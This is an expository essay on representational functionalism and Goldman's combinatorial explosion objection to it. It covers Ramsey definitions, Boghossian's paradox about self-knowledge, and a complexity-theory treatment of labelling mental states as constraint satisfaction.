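# Representational functionalism and the combinatorial explosion objection

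## What representational functionalism says about knowing one's own mind

Representational functionalism is a hypothesis about how people know what they themselves think, want and feel. On this hypothesis, a speaker who says "I am thirsty" has compared a present state of mind with a description, stored in memory, of what typically causes thirst and what thirst typically causes. The philosopher Alvin Goldman rejected the hypothesis in "The Psychology of Folk Psychology" (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 1993). (Folk psychology is the understanding of minds that people have without training in psychology.) One of his objections was that a person might have to identify a great many other mental states to identify any one of them, so the work would grow out of all proportion. He called this a combinatorial explosion. Two years later, in "Two kinds of representational functionalism", Joel Pust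 replied that the objection defeats only an implausible version of the hypothesis.

To follow the dispute one needs a few distinctions that everyday talk about minds has no use for.

### Attitudes, contents and roles

Suppose Anna believes that there is water in the glass in front of her. She could instead hope or fear that there is. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes, and they distinguish the attitude type, such as belief, hope, fear, desire or intention, from the attitude content. The content is what Anna believes or hopes, and in English the words after "that" usually state it. Type and content vary independently. Anna can stop believing that there is water in the glass and still hope that there is, and she can believe any number of different things.

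A person who reports an attitude has to identify both its content and its type, such as wanting or believing. In "The Mentalizing Folk", a chapter of Sperber's collection *Metarepresentations* (2000), Goldman asks how someone decides that he wants a cookie rather than that he believes he will get one. Both states concern the same person and the same cookie, so thinking about the cookie won't help him tell the desire from the belief.

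Philosophers also distinguish a kind of state from its particular occurrences. The thirst Anna feels at noon on Tuesday is a token state, meaning one occurrence in one person at one time. If she is thirsty again at six, that is another token of the same kind.

Functionalism is the view that Anna's state at noon counts as thirst because of its causes and effects, whatever it consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates the view with an account of pain that it admits is simplistic. Bodily injury tends to cause pain. Pain tends to cause the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, if no stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. These typical causes and effects make up the functional role of pain. In humans, some kind of nerve activity may fill the role. Something else may fill it in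 a creature with a very different body, and a functionalist would still say that the creature is in pain. Ned Block's *What Is Functionalism?* (2007) compares this to a functional reading of the word "carburetor", on which anything that mixes gasoline and air and sends the mixture to the ignition chamber is a carburetor. Block adds that functionalism is primarily about kinds of state, so its claim about pain concerns what all pains have in common. Most functionalists are willing to accept that each individual pain is a physical event.

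Functionalists include a state's relations to other mental states in its role. Behaviourists had instead tried to define each mental state by the behaviour it disposes a person to produce, but hardly any mental state produces behaviour by itself. In Block's example, someone who wants an ice-cream cone will reach for one only if she knows that it is an ice-cream cone and has no more important conflicting desire, such as the desire to lose weight. Including these relations raises a worry about circularity, since the definitions of belief and desire seem to refer to each other.

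### Defining thirst and a belief together

A toy theory is enough to show both the worry and its cure. It has three sentences:

1. Lack of water causes thirst.
2. Light from water in the glass, on reaching the eyes, causes the belief that there is water in the glass.
3. Thirst, together with the belief that there is water in the glass, causes reaching for the glass.

The theory is much too simple to be true (Anna may not reach for the water if she thinks it is dirty), but it has the right structure. However, if we use it to define thirst and belief in the ordinary way, the definitions are circular. Thirst is the state that is caused by lack of water and that, together with the belief that there is water in the glass, causes reaching. To apply this definition, one must already know what the belief is. The belief is the state that is caused by light from the water and that, together with thirst,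 causes reaching. To apply this second definition, one must already know what thirst is.

David Lewis found a way out in 1972, with a technique that he took over from Frank Ramsey. First join the three sentences with "and". Then replace "thirst", wherever it occurs, by the variable x₁, and replace the whole phrase "the belief that there is water in the glass" by x₂. The result is a pattern with two gaps in it:

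> T(x₁, x₂) = lack of water causes x₁, light from water in the glass causes x₂, and x₁ and x₂ together cause reaching for the glass.

Finally, state that something fits the pattern. With the symbol ∃ for "there is", this gives the Ramsey sentence of the theory:

> ∃x₁ ∃x₂ T(x₁, x₂)

A Ramsey definition of a mental term adds one clause to this sentence:

> y is thirsty if and only if ∃x₁ ∃x₂ [T(x₁, x₂) and y has x₁].
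>
> y believes that there is water in the glass if and only if ∃x₁ ∃x₂ [T(x₁, x₂) and y has x₂].

In words, Anna is thirsty if she is in a state that is caused by lack of water and that, together with another state caused by light from the water, makes her reach for the glass. The definitions are no longer circular, because the right-hand side of each contains no mental words. It mentions water, light, eyes, an arm movement and causation. A pair of equations works in much the same way. Nobody can find x from x + y = 10 without knowing y. Adding x − y = 4 fixes both numbers, at 7 and 3, though neither was known in advance. Block quotes the philosopher D. M. Armstrong, who similarly says that the concepts of purpose, perception and belief "must be introduced together or not at all."

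The drawback of this solution is that the definition of thirst contains the entire theory, even the clause about light and eyes, which seems to concern only the belief. The definitions of thirst and of the belief differ only in their last few words. A realistic theory would relate thirst to many other states, and the definition of thirst would contain every one of those relations. The variable x₂ stands for a belief with one particular content, so the theory would need another variable to treat the belief that there is juice in the glass in the same way. Something other than thirst may also fit the pattern. Lack of water also causes a dry mouth, and a dry mouth together with the sight of water may well make a person reach. Functionalists therefore require, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that exactly one set of states within each individual satisfies the definitions.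 A serious theory would have to contain enough detail to exclude the dry mouth.

This leaves open who, if anyone, has the theory in mind, because Lewis's construction would work as well for a theory that nobody had thought of.

### Three claims under one name

"Functionalism" can therefore mean any of three claims, which are easy to confuse. For thirst, the claims are as follows.

1. What makes a state thirst is its functional role. This is functionalism in the sense already given, and Block calls it metaphysical functionalism.
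2. The word "thirst" means, roughly, "the state with that functional role". This is analytic functionalism, a claim about language.
3. People have a description of that role in memory, and they use it when they judge that they are thirsty. This is representational functionalism, a claim about psychology.

Metaphysical functionalism could be true even if representational functionalism is false. Block describes a simple drinks machine, which he says no functionalist would credit with desires. It has two internal states, S₁ and S₂, and part of what defines S₁ is that a machine in S₁ goes into S₂ when someone inserts a nickel. The machine can be in S₁ without containing any description of S₁, so having a state that plays a role doesn't require representing that role. Psychofunctionalists look to scientific psychology for the roles that define mental states. If they are right, the defining description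 of thirst may include facts that no layperson has heard of, but a layperson will still know when she is thirsty, just as people recognised water by its look and taste long before anyone knew its chemical composition.

The opposite combination is also possible. Goldman points out in Sperber's collection that mental states might turn out to be neural states, although people without scientific training presumably do not think of their beliefs and desires that way. Ordinary people could conceive of thirst as whatever state has certain causes and effects, even if thirst is in fact a neural state.

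The distinction between what mental terms mean and what people have stored in memory is harder to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) separates two things that philosophers have called folk psychology. One is a theory of behaviour that the brain represents and draws on. The other, which comes from Lewis, consists of the platitudes about the mind that ordinary people are inclined to endorse. Anna will readily agree that thirsty people tend to drink, but it does not follow that she consults this platitude, or anything like it, when she notices that she herself is thirsty. Analytic functionalism requires only that she agree with the platitude, while representational functionalism requires that her brain represent and use it, or some tacit version of it.

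Goldman's arguments about representational functionalism concern what information people have and what they could do with it. He presented them as bearing on the meaning of mental words, which may seem to conflate two of the claims. He could do so because he thought of a speaker's understanding of a mental word in terms of what the speaker has in memory for it. A philosopher who thinks shared platitudes fix the meaning of mental words can accept everything Goldman says about memory and remain an analytic functionalist.

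He had a separate argument against analytic functionalism about sensations. *Self-Ascription Without Qualia* (Chalmers 1993) reports his argument that we can imagine a system that is the same as a human being under every functional description but has no pains or sensations of colour, so our concept of pain cannot be wholly functional. David Chalmers agrees, though he names Armstrong, Daniel Dennett and Sydney Shoemaker among those who would not. Whether the argument succeeds depends on what is conceivable, not on how people recognise their own pains, and the dispute over combinatorial explosion does not depend on it.

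### Why anyone would put the description in the head

The case for a stored theory is strongest when it comes to understanding other people. John sees Betty driving towards a red light and predicts that she will stop. One explanation, given in the encyclopedia's entry on folk psychology, is that John reasons from three premises: Betty wants to be safe, she believes that it is safest to stop at red lights, and people by and large do what they believe will get them what they want. The last premise is a small piece of psychological theory. The view that people understand minds through such a theory is called the "theory-theory", and its supporters often compare the theory to the grammar of a language, which speakers use without being able to state it. The comparison also helps representational functionalism answer a simple objection, because Anna's inability to recite the functional role of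 thirst does not show that she has no description of it.

If people use a functional description to apply the word "desire" to others, they plausibly apply it to themselves in the same way. Desire seems to mean the same thing in "she wants a cookie" and "I want a cookie", and the account is simpler if a single entry in memory serves for both. These reasons are not conclusive, because even if one concept covers both cases, people might have a way of applying it to themselves that they cannot use on anyone else.

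The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik defended the economical view in *How we know our minds* (1993), published in the same issue of the journal as Goldman's article. Adults think they infer what is in other people's minds but know their own directly from experience, and Gopnik argued that this direct self-knowledge is an illusion. Her evidence was that many three-year-olds misreport mental states they were in only a moment earlier and have similar trouble with other people's. On her account, children adopt a new model of the mind at about four, one that treats mental states as representations, and this changes how they understand both themselves and others. Elsewhere she and her colleagues have compared the growing child to a scientist who replaces one theory with a better one.

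The issue thus contained two opposed accounts of self-knowledge, though Gopnik and Goldman were not quite arguing over the same proposition. Gopnik's evidence, if it holds up, supports the view that children and adults apply some sort of theory to themselves. It does not show that the theory consists of functional roles. Goldman later complained, in his chapter in Sperber's volume, that psychologists of this school give few specifics about what each mental concept contains or the inferences people use to apply it. Representational functionalism does give these specifics, so it can be tested against what people are able to do.

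### The matching model

Goldman's test depends on a model of how people apply mental words to themselves. On this model, a competent speaker associates each mental word with an entry in memory, which Goldman calls a category representation. Anna has one for "thirst", another for "hunger" and another for "belief". When she considers what state she is in, her mind also contains a representation of her current state, called the instance representation. If this matches the entry for "thirst", she judges that she is thirsty (a self-ascription) and may say so.

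So far the model is neutral about what the entries contain. A representational functionalist says they contain functional roles. They could instead contain descriptions of what it is like to be in each state, which is roughly what Goldman went on to propose. Both proposals use the same matching process, so they can be compared on equal terms.

Goldman borrowed the model from the psychology of vision. A person who looks at a mug and calls it a mug must compare information from the light reaching her eyes with something in memory that goes with the word. Goldman's sources seem to have included Irving Biederman's theory of recognition by components, judging from the joint bibliography attached to Dittrich and Lea's commentary *Intentionality, mind and folk psychology* (1993). Biederman proposed that the visual system breaks an object up into simple volumes, such as cylinders and blocks, and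 recognises the object by how they fit together. A mug, for example, is a cylinder with a curved handle at the side, and a bucket is a cylinder with the same handle across the top. The proposal is about what is in memory, but it also takes account of what the eye can supply. Edges and their arrangement are available in the image, so the visual system could use a description in terms of volumes.

Goldman inferred from this that we can find out what a category representation contains by looking at which instance representations are available to trigger a match and which are not. For example, we can tell without examining anyone's brain that people don't recognise apples by comparing them with a stored description of apple DNA, because they recognise apples at a glance and a glance gives no information about DNA. A geneticist may know a good deal about apple DNA, but she doesn't use that knowledge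 when she picks an apple out of the fruit bowl.

The rule applies to the description that a person uses on a given kind of occasion, and she may have other information in memory under the same word. It can reasonably require only enough information, at the time of the judgement, to favour the right entry over its rivals, without a check of every item in the description. People can recognise a chair, for example, when a table hides half of it. A functionalist might use either point to resist Goldman, for instance by arguing that a small part of the functional role is enough to tell thirst from hunger.

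Under this rule, if Anna's entry for "thirst" is the toy definition, she can match her present state to it only by representing that state as one that lack of water caused, and that would make her reach for the glass if she also had the belief about the water. Representing it as a familiar dry, nagging feeling isn't enough, because the entry is purely functional and doesn't include how thirst feels. Goldman argued that people often lack the information they need, since they may not know the causes and effects of their states and can hardly detect what those states would have led to in other circumstances. He also argued that because the entry mentions a belief, Anna must identify that further state, which has a role of its own. When Anna looks at a mug, reflected light brings its shape to her eyes, but it is much less clear what could inform her of a mental state's causal history, or of a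 tendency in it that nothing has yet triggered.

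## Unknown causes and effects, and facts about what would have happened

Goldman illustrated the trouble with an ordinary plan for dinner. In "The Mentalizing Folk" (2000) he says he can tell that he now intends to cook shrimp, even if he doesn't know what prompted the intention and has done nothing about it. He may not have bought the shrimp yet. Still, he has no difficulty in telling that this is an intention. His first argument against representational functionalism generalises from cases like this one:

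1. If a person identifies her present state by matching it with a stored functional role, she needs information about what caused the state or what it has caused.
2. People often identify a present state without any such information.
3. So people often identify their present states in some other way.

Pust aimed his reply at the combinatorial explosion, so it doesn't help a functionalist here. A functionalist could most obviously resist premise 2. Goldman's example mentions only outside stimuli and behaviour, whereas a functional role also includes relations to other mental states. Perhaps he remembers thinking about pasta, rejecting it and settling on shrimp. He would then know something about where the intention came from, but only because he had already identified other states of his own, such as considering and rejecting. Besides, many states come with no such memories. A harder case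 for the functionalist than the shrimp is one where Anna believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but has no idea where she learned this and hasn't acted on it for years. If someone asks whether she believes it, she can still say so at once.

In other cases the effects have not had time to occur. In *Content and Self-Knowledge*, Paul Boghossian (1989) imagines someone who thinks that even lousy composers sometimes write great arias. She knows immediately what she has thought, before the thought could have influenced her behaviour. Boghossian uses the example against Gilbert Ryle, who held that people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by noticing patterns in behaviour. Boghossian expects any account on which people infer their thoughts from evidence to fail in a similar way, because one should be able to describe someone who lacks the evidence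 and still knows what she is thinking.

A thought may almost immediately cause the thinker to judge that she is having it. Functionalists could include this effect in the thought's functional role, but it would be useless as evidence, because Anna cannot work out that she is thirsty from the fact that she has judged herself to be thirsty.

A functionalist might also say that the matching is unconscious, and that Anna's brain has information about causes that she cannot report. This is a fair reply to the shrimp example, which shows only what Goldman could tell about himself. It turns premise 2 into an empirical claim that nobody can settle by reflection. But the reply seems unlikely to be true in the Canberra case, because Anna's brain would have to keep a record of how she acquired the belief long after she had forgotten how, and use that record whenever she said what she believed.

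People sometimes use functional information to work out their own mental states. In a 1993 commentary on Goldman and Gopnik, Zelazo and Frye point out that a person may conclude that she must have thought one thing even though she remembers thinking another. For example, Anna might find an umbrella in her bag on a dry afternoon and conclude that she must have expected rain. Zelazo and Frye add that introspection is always retrospection, since the moment a person reports has already passed. If they are right, one can't confine functional information to the distant past by definition. But representational functionalism still has to explain both Anna's conclusion that she expected rain, which she plainly infers from evidence, and her knowledge that she is thirsty, which seems to require no such inference.

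### From what a state has done to what it would do

Functionalists don't claim that an intention always produces its typical effects. A wine glass is fragile even if it never breaks, and in the same way a state can be an intention to cook shrimp even if nobody ever buys any shrimp. What matters is that the state would lead to a purchase in the right conditions, for instance if Goldman passed a fishmonger with money in his pocket and had not changed his mind. Goldman anticipated this reply, and his second argument is directed at it:

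1. A functional role consists largely of subjunctive properties, which are facts about what a state would cause, or would have caused, in other circumstances.
2. To match a token state with a functional role, a person therefore needs information about the state's subjunctive properties.
3. It is unclear how a person could detect the subjunctive properties of a token state.
4. So it is unclear how people could find out what states they are in by matching them with functional roles.

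This conclusion is more cautious than the shrimp argument's. Goldman calls it "radically unclear" how anyone could detect such properties, but does not claim to have proved that no one could. A functionalist could answer him by describing a method that works.

People know many subjunctive facts about other things. Anna knows, without dropping a sugar cube in her tea, that it would dissolve. She recognises the cube as sugar by its look or taste, and she knows from experience that sugar dissolves. She could know the tendencies of her intention in the same way only if she could first recognise it as an intention by some feature other than its tendencies. But then she would have identified the state before using the stored role, and the role would only help her predict what she will do next. So the fact that people easily know that sugar is soluble does not help representational functionalism.

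A more promising method is to test the state in imagination. Adam Morton's commentary *Heuristics and Counterfactual Self-knowledge* (1993) cites Robert Gordon's defence of the simulation theory. On that theory, people predict behaviour by imagining themselves in a situation, without having to apply a psychological theory. Anna might use imagination as a rough test of her present state. She pictures a glass of cold water and notices that she would gulp it down. Because she is in the state while she imagines the glass, the state can influence the result, so she learns something about its tendencies before she has named it.

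This partly answers premise 3, and people seem to do something like it in doubtful cases. Someone who can't tell whether she is hungry or only bored may ask herself whether she would eat dry bread. But each test covers only one circumstance, and several states may give the same result. Anna would also gulp the water down if she had a pill to swallow. The result of the test is also something like an urge or an expectation, which she must then identify. And she doesn't seem to run any tests in the ordinary case, so this method is unlikely to be how people usually know such things.

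D. M. Armstrong, whose own theory defines mental states by their causes and effects, objected in his commentary *Causes are perceived and introspected* (1993) that people can perceive and introspect causes. Some experiences support him. When a door slams and Anna jumps, she seems to be aware, without inferring it, that the noise startled her. If this is genuine awareness of a cause, people have more causal information about their own states than Goldman allowed. But this information is about something that actually happened. It gives Anna no access to a tendency that nothing has yet triggered, or to the forgotten origin of her belief about Canberra. So introspection of causes would weaken the shrimp argument in a range of cases but do little against the argument about dispositions.

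### Detecting a role without representing it

Both arguments depend on the assumption that anyone who uses a functional role to identify a state needs information about that state's causes and effects. A functionalist can instead explain self-ascription by a mechanism that needs no such information. The mercury level in a thermometer indicates the temperature because mercury expands as it warms, though the thermometer contains no description of what heat is or what else it does. Now suppose that a neural state, N, plays the role of thirst in Anna, so that lack of water causes N and N tends to make her drink. A mechanism in her might respond to N by producing the judgement "I am thirsty". As long as N plays that role in her, the mechanism will give the right answer, although it registers nothing about N's causes or effects. N's role will still be what makes it thirst.

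Similarly, people could recognise water without knowing its chemistry. In Boghossian's own example, a person can see that a coin is round without knowing how the molecules at its edge are arranged.

The reply requires something for the mechanism to respond to. If one neural state plays the role of thirst in the morning and a quite different one plays it in the evening, the mechanism must respond to both and to very little else. This is a minor problem for thirst but a bigger one for belief, because Anna has an enormous number of beliefs, and it is not obvious that they share any detectable feature besides behaving as beliefs do. They may still share one, because a role can be realised differently in different creatures without being realised in different ways within a single brain.

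Goldman would probably answer that a functionalist who explains self-ascription like this has abandoned the theory. Anna's mechanism requires a present state to match some pattern that N fits. That pattern isn't a description of causes and effects, so the stored concept that she applies to herself is no longer a functional concept.

This doesn't quite follow. A pharmacist's concept of a sleeping pill is functional, since a sleeping pill is a pill that makes people sleep. But she recognises the tablets on her shelf by their colour and the letters stamped on them, without waiting for anyone to fall asleep. That doesn't make her concept the concept of a small blue tablet, because she would still call the tablets sleeping pills if the manufacturer made them white, and would stop if they turned out to be chalk. In the same way, Anna's entry for "thirst" might contain a functional role even though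 a separate mechanism connects the entry with N. She can use the role to predict that a drink will help once she has judged that she is thirsty, and to judge that someone else is thirsty.

Georges Rey titled his commentary "Why presume analyses are on-line?", and his question applies here. An analysis may correctly state what a concept is even though nobody runs through it each time they use the concept. Rey cites a 1975 article by Fodor, Fodor and Garrett, who argued that people do not mentally replace words with their definitions when they understand a sentence. If someone can understand "bachelor" without first turning it into "unmarried man", then perhaps Anna can apply "thirst" to herself without consulting the role that defines it.

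However, something must connect the mechanism with the right entry. The pharmacist can rely on the stamp because somebody tested the pills and knows what they do. If Anna had to learn the connection by observing what causes N and what N causes, she would need the information that Goldman says is missing, at least while she was learning. An innate connection would avoid this. Goldman cannot object merely because the theory needs a connection, since his own theory needs one too. He thinks people recognise their attitudes by conscious characteristics that they can introspect, and he says a child acquiring the concept of belief must link it to the right characteristics.

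So Goldman's answer restricts representational functionalism without refuting all of it. If people recognise their present states the way a thermometer registers heat, they don't use the stored role to do so, and the theory is false about that kind of self-ascription. It could still be true about what the concept contains and how people apply it to others, but the restriction makes the theory less economical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether people attribute mental states to themselves by quite different mechanisms from those they use on others. If they do, a functionalist can still say that the mechanisms lead to the same entry in memory.

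Another option is to keep a single entry and add a description of how thirst feels. If the feeling is enough for a match, the causal part again plays no role when Anna judges that she is thirsty. If she also has to check the causal part, Goldman's two arguments still apply.

### Boghossian on inspecting one's own thoughts

Boghossian gives a closely related argument about the content of a thought more than its attitude type. Suppose Anna thinks that water is wet. According to the functionalist theories he has in mind, her thought is about water rather than gin because of its causal role in her reasoning and behaviour. To know that she had a thought about water, it seems, she would have to know that it has the causal role of a water thought. But Hume observed that one cannot discover what a thing causes just by inspecting it. One has to watch how it behaves over time. Anna would then have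 to infer what she is thinking from causal facts she may not know.

Boghossian considers whether Anna knows her thoughts by inference, by inner observation, or on the basis of no evidence. He doubts that she could know all of them by inference, for a reason that doesn't depend on functionalism. On the view of justification he finds plausible, a person who infers a conclusion from a premise must know that she believes the premise. If Anna infers from another belief that she believes it is Tuesday, she must already know that she has that other belief. If she knows this by inference too, she needs a third belief, and so on without end. So she must know some of her states without inferring them.

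He argues against inner observation from the principle that nobody can tell by mere inspection that an object has a given relational property. A relational property is one that a thing has because of how it stands to other things, as a woman is an aunt because of her siblings' children. His two grounds for the principle are that inspection reveals at most a thing's intrinsic properties, which do not depend on its relations to anything else, and that knowing these is not enough for knowing the relational ones. A causal role is relational, so by this principle inner observation will not reveal it.

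The remaining possibility is that people know their own thoughts without evidence. Some knowledge does work this way. "I am here now" is true whenever anyone thinks it, and the thinker needs no evidence for it. Tyler Burge had proposed that some self-knowledge is similar. If Anna judges that she is thinking that writing requires concentration, she thinks that very thought in making the judgement, so the judgement is true. Boghossian replies that this covers very few cases, since Anna could be wrong if she judged that she fears or believes that writing requires concentration. He also notes that adults are generally better than children at reporting their inner states, and that people can pay more or less attention to their thoughts. Both facts would be odd if self-knowledge required no evidence.

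Boghossian presents the result as a paradox and admits he cannot see how to resolve it. He never seriously suggests that people don't know their own minds. Goldman is in an easier position, because he can treat the fact that people recognise their own mental states as evidence against one theory of how they do it, and offer another.

Boghossian discusses an apparent counterexample to the principle about inspection. People can see that a coin is a dime, although being a dime depends on the coin's relations to a society and its economy. He answers by imagining a currency in which all coins look exactly alike and a coin's value depends only on the mint that made it. Nobody could tell the value of such a coin by looking at it. We can recognise real dimes only because their value correlates with intrinsic features such as size and inscription. Thoughts, he says, have no intrinsic feature that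 correlates with their content in this way. Even if they did, a person who relied on it would be inferring the content from the feature and a known correlation, and that is not how we know our thoughts.

The thermometer reply challenges both parts of this answer. Early in the paper, Boghossian declines to assume the language of thought hypothesis, that thinking uses something like sentences in an inner code. He accepts that the hypothesis would imply a correlation between the intrinsic, formal properties of thoughts and their contents. If the hypothesis is true, thoughts have a feature that a mechanism can respond to, and his claim that they have none is false. Like a thermometer, the mechanism doesn't need to infer anything from the correlation. Lecture notes from an MIT philosophy course criticize the principle about inspection for relying much too heavily on features of outer perception,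 such as seeing a dime, and then raise the case of hearing speech.

Someone who knows English hears what another person has said without seeming to hear a noise first and then work out its meaning. Yet the noise's meaning depends on its relations to a community of speakers. Boghossian could reply that the listener makes a very fast unconscious inference. If so, knowledge can seem direct and still involve inference, and the fact that we don't seem to infer our own thoughts would no longer give him a reason to deny that we do.

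Boghossian's better reply to the thermometer example concerns justification. He describes Sam, who believes for no good reason that he is clairvoyant. Sam comes to believe that the President is in New York, despite convincing news reports that place him in Washington. The reports are a hoax, and Sam really is reliably clairvoyant. Boghossian denies that Sam's belief is justified, because it is irrational from Sam's point of view. A reliable mechanism might likewise give Anna true beliefs about her thirst without giving her knowledge. The cases differ, though, because Sam ignores strong evidence against his belief, while Anna has none against hers. In any case, this reply would not help Goldman, because his arguments concern the process that produces self-ascriptions, not whether they are justified.

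### Which versions of functionalism are affected

Goldman's two arguments are strongest against the hypothesis that people identify all their present states by matching them with purely functional descriptions. Beliefs with forgotten origins and intentions that have not yet led to anything are good evidence against it. The arguments do not apply to metaphysical functionalism, or to a more modest representational functionalism on which the stored role belongs to the concept but some other mechanism applies the concept to oneself. They apply to analytic functionalism only if the meaning of a mental word must be what a speaker uses to apply it, and Rey's question is a reason to doubt that.

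Boghossian's argument applies more widely because it doesn't rely on stored descriptions. If it succeeds, it is a problem for any theory on which causal role fixes content, whether or not people represent that role, and for any theory on which content depends on the thinker's surroundings. Since so many theories of content face this problem, and Boghossian himself cannot accept the conclusion, it is more natural to suspect the principle about inspection than functionalism.

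Even if the principle is true, it may not be a problem for all functionalists. Many take thirst to be a second-order property, the property of having some state or other that plays the thirst role. Armstrong and Lewis held instead, as George Bealer explains, that a mental property is contingently identical to the first-order property that plays the role. On their view, thirst in Anna is N. If N is an intrinsic property of her brain state, she can detect her thirst without detecting anything relational, although she still needs a way to connect N with the word "thirst". Bealer also rejects their view, but by a separate argument about self-consciousness.

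## Why identifying one state may require identifying too many others

Suppose that, contrary to Goldman's first two arguments, Anna can detect what caused each of her present states and what each would lead to. She finds that state A, in combination with state B, will make her reach for the glass. Whether this is a sign that A is thirst depends on what B is. If B is the belief that there is water in the glass, A may well be thirst. If B is the belief that the glass is about to topple, A is more likely to be a desire to keep the carpet dry. So Anna has to classify B before she can classify A, and to classify B she would also have to classify the other states that are its causes and effects.

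Goldman's third argument generalises from this:

1. The type of a token state depends on its functional role.
2. The role includes relations to other mental states of particular types.
3. So to match a state with a role, a person has to identify the types of the states it is related to.
4. The types of those states depend in turn on their relations to further states.
5. So to identify one state, a person may have to identify very many others.
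6. People identify their own states too quickly and easily to be doing so much work.
7. So people do not identify their states by matching them with functional roles.

Goldman was more cautious than the phrase "combinatorial explosion" might suggest. In 1993 he claimed only that a simple functionalist model could lead to one, and in 2000 he called it a threat. Caution is warranted because step 5 combines two separate problems. The first is circularity. If Anna must classify B before A and A before B, she will never classify either, however fast she works. The second is the amount of work, which might be too great even if there were a place to start.

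Step 6 relies on what cognitive scientists call the tractable cognition thesis, the idea that human minds can do only what a finite system with limited resources could compute. Iris van Rooij discusses it in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008). If the thesis is right, psychologists have a reason to reject any theory that requires people to perform a computation no brain could finish in time, even if the theory fits everything else they know. Goldman's argument is an early application of the same idea to self-knowledge.

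### Defining a state and finding it

A Ramsey definition breaks the circle, as the toy theory showed. To apply the definition of thirst, Anna has to find a pair of states that fits the pattern T(x₁, x₂). The first member of that pair is her thirst. But the definition requires only that such a pair exist, and it includes no procedure for finding one.

The rules and printed digits of a Sudoku puzzle determine what goes in every empty square, but finding the solution can still be hard. An adult who knows the rules may not know how to proceed, and may take all evening to complete a grid that a child could then check in a few minutes.

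In Anna's case the search is short. Suppose she has three states to consider: A, B and a dry mouth, C. There are six ways to put two of them into the two gaps in the pattern. Lack of water did not cause B, so B can't go in the first gap. Light from the water caused only B, so nothing else can go in the second. That leaves A with B and C with B, and Anna can decide between them by finding out whether the dry mouth helps to make her reach. (If it does, both pairs fit, and she needs a better theory.)

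The search is short because the toy theory connects each gap directly with something outside the mind. More realistic definitions have far fewer of these direct connections. In a doctoral thesis on the theory-theory, Maibom (2000) gives a Ramsey definition of belief in general. Instances of x₁ are caused by the environment and by other instances of x₁. Together with instances of x₂, they cause instances of x₃ and some characteristic behaviour. Belief is whatever fits x₁, desire is whatever fits x₂, and intention is whatever fits x₃.

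Anna may have a belief that she inferred from other beliefs and that has not yet affected anything she does. Such a belief has no direct connection with the environment or behaviour. To see that it fits x₁, she has to see that the states connected to it fit x₁, x₂ or x₃, which amounts to identifying them as beliefs, desires and intentions without using those words. So removing the mental words from the definition does not spare her the work in step 3.

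An analytic functionalist can accept this, since she need not claim that anyone uses the definition to identify anything. Maibom thinks that Goldman's criticism does not affect the theory-theory either, because the theory-theory is about what causes people to attribute mental states and needs no functionalist definitions. She also cites two 1993 replies to Goldman. She takes Campbell and Bickhard's reply to show that his account of categorisation is flawed, and Loar's to show that functionalist theories of self-knowledge can survive his criticism. But a representational functionalist can't separate defining a state from identifying it so neatly, and has to explain how people carry out the search.

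### How much work a naive search would take

Two calculations give an idea of the work involved. The numbers are invented for illustration, and neither calculation is Goldman's.

Suppose first that every mental state has ten mental relata, meaning ten other mental states among its typical causes and effects. To classify A, Anna turns to its ten relata, then to the ten relata of each of those, and so on. By the time she has gone four steps from A, the number of states she has visited is

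> 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111.

Two more steps would bring it to 1,111,111.

This assumes that she never meets the same state twice. If only fifty of her states are relevant, she must eventually repeat one, and by keeping a record she could stop after fifty visits. But her procedure is then circular. When she gets back to A, she has classified nothing, because she put off each state until she had classified another. She will have to guess some labels and see whether they fit together.

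The second calculation is about how many guesses there are. Suppose that each of the fifty tokens may be a belief, a desire, a hope, an intention or a case of thirst. There are five options for the first token, five for the second whichever she chose for the first, and so on, so the number of ways to label all fifty is

> 5 × 5 × … × 5 = 5⁵⁰ ≈ 9 × 10³⁴.

Going through all the labellings at a billion a second would take about 200 million times the present age of the universe, and a fifty-first token would multiply the time by five. Checking any one labelling is much easier. Fifty states with ten relata each have 250 relations between them, since every relation joins two states, and Anna would only have to check whether the labels at the two ends of each relation are compatible.

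### Why the numbers prove less than they seem to

A person solving a sudoku uses the printed digits to rule out others, and each digit she fills in rules out more, so she doesn't have to write out every possible grid. Computer scientists call sudoku a constraint satisfaction problem, because the solver has to label a set of items without breaking any constraint on which labels can go together. She solves it by pruning, which means discarding labels, or combinations of labels, before trying them out in full.

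Pruning can save a vast amount of work. Suppose Anna's fifty states formed a chain, with each related only to its neighbours. She could start at one end and cross out any label for the second state that is incompatible with every label for the first. She could then do the same for the third state, using only the labels that remain for the second, and so on along the chain. At the far end, she could pick any remaining label and work back, choosing a compatible label from those left for each state, without ever having to undo a choice. Each of the 49 links requires at most 25 comparisons, so the total is at most 49 × 25 = 1,225.

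Mental states do not form a chain. In other networks, the number of steps depends on how densely the states are connected. If k is the size of the largest group of states that Anna must consider together, a method of the same kind takes roughly 50 × 5ᵏ steps. For a chain, k is 2. If each of the fifty states is related to ten others, k is at least 11, and with k = 11 the formula gives about 2.4 billion steps. That is still a lot for a judgement that seems to take no time, although it is smaller than the naive figure by a factor of more than 10²⁵.

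Some networks are hard to label by any known method. Deciding whether three colours are enough for a map, if neighbouring countries must differ, is a constraint satisfaction problem. No known method is fast for all maps, and most computer scientists think none exists. If functional roles could impose any constraints on neighbouring states, labelling mental states could be just as hard. The same difficulty arises for a theory on which people decide what to believe by making their beliefs cohere as well as they can. *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, a chapter of the guide *Cognition and Intractability*, treats this as a constraint satisfaction problem and traces some of the sources of its intractability. A functionalist could do the same for self-ascription by asking which features make a network of mental states hard to label and whether people's actual networks have them.

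But a result about the worst case may not apply to Anna. *Tractability and the computational mind*, an overview of complexity theory's bearing on cognition, stresses that the theory defines hard problems by how the work of solving them grows as their size increases without limit. Anna has a limited number of states, and the connections between them may be of a kind that makes the problem easy.

Van Rooij has proposed a standard that allows for this, called fixed-parameter tractability. Many cognitive scientists call a problem tractable only if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. Her standard is looser and lets the work explode as a particular quantity grows, if that quantity stays small in the cases people face. In the formula 50 × 5ᵏ, for example, the work explodes as k grows, but if k stays at 2, a hundred times as many states means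 only a hundred times as many steps. *Tractability and the computational mind* reports several cases, in work on categorisation, language and social reasoning, where the usual standard is too strict and the looser one does better.

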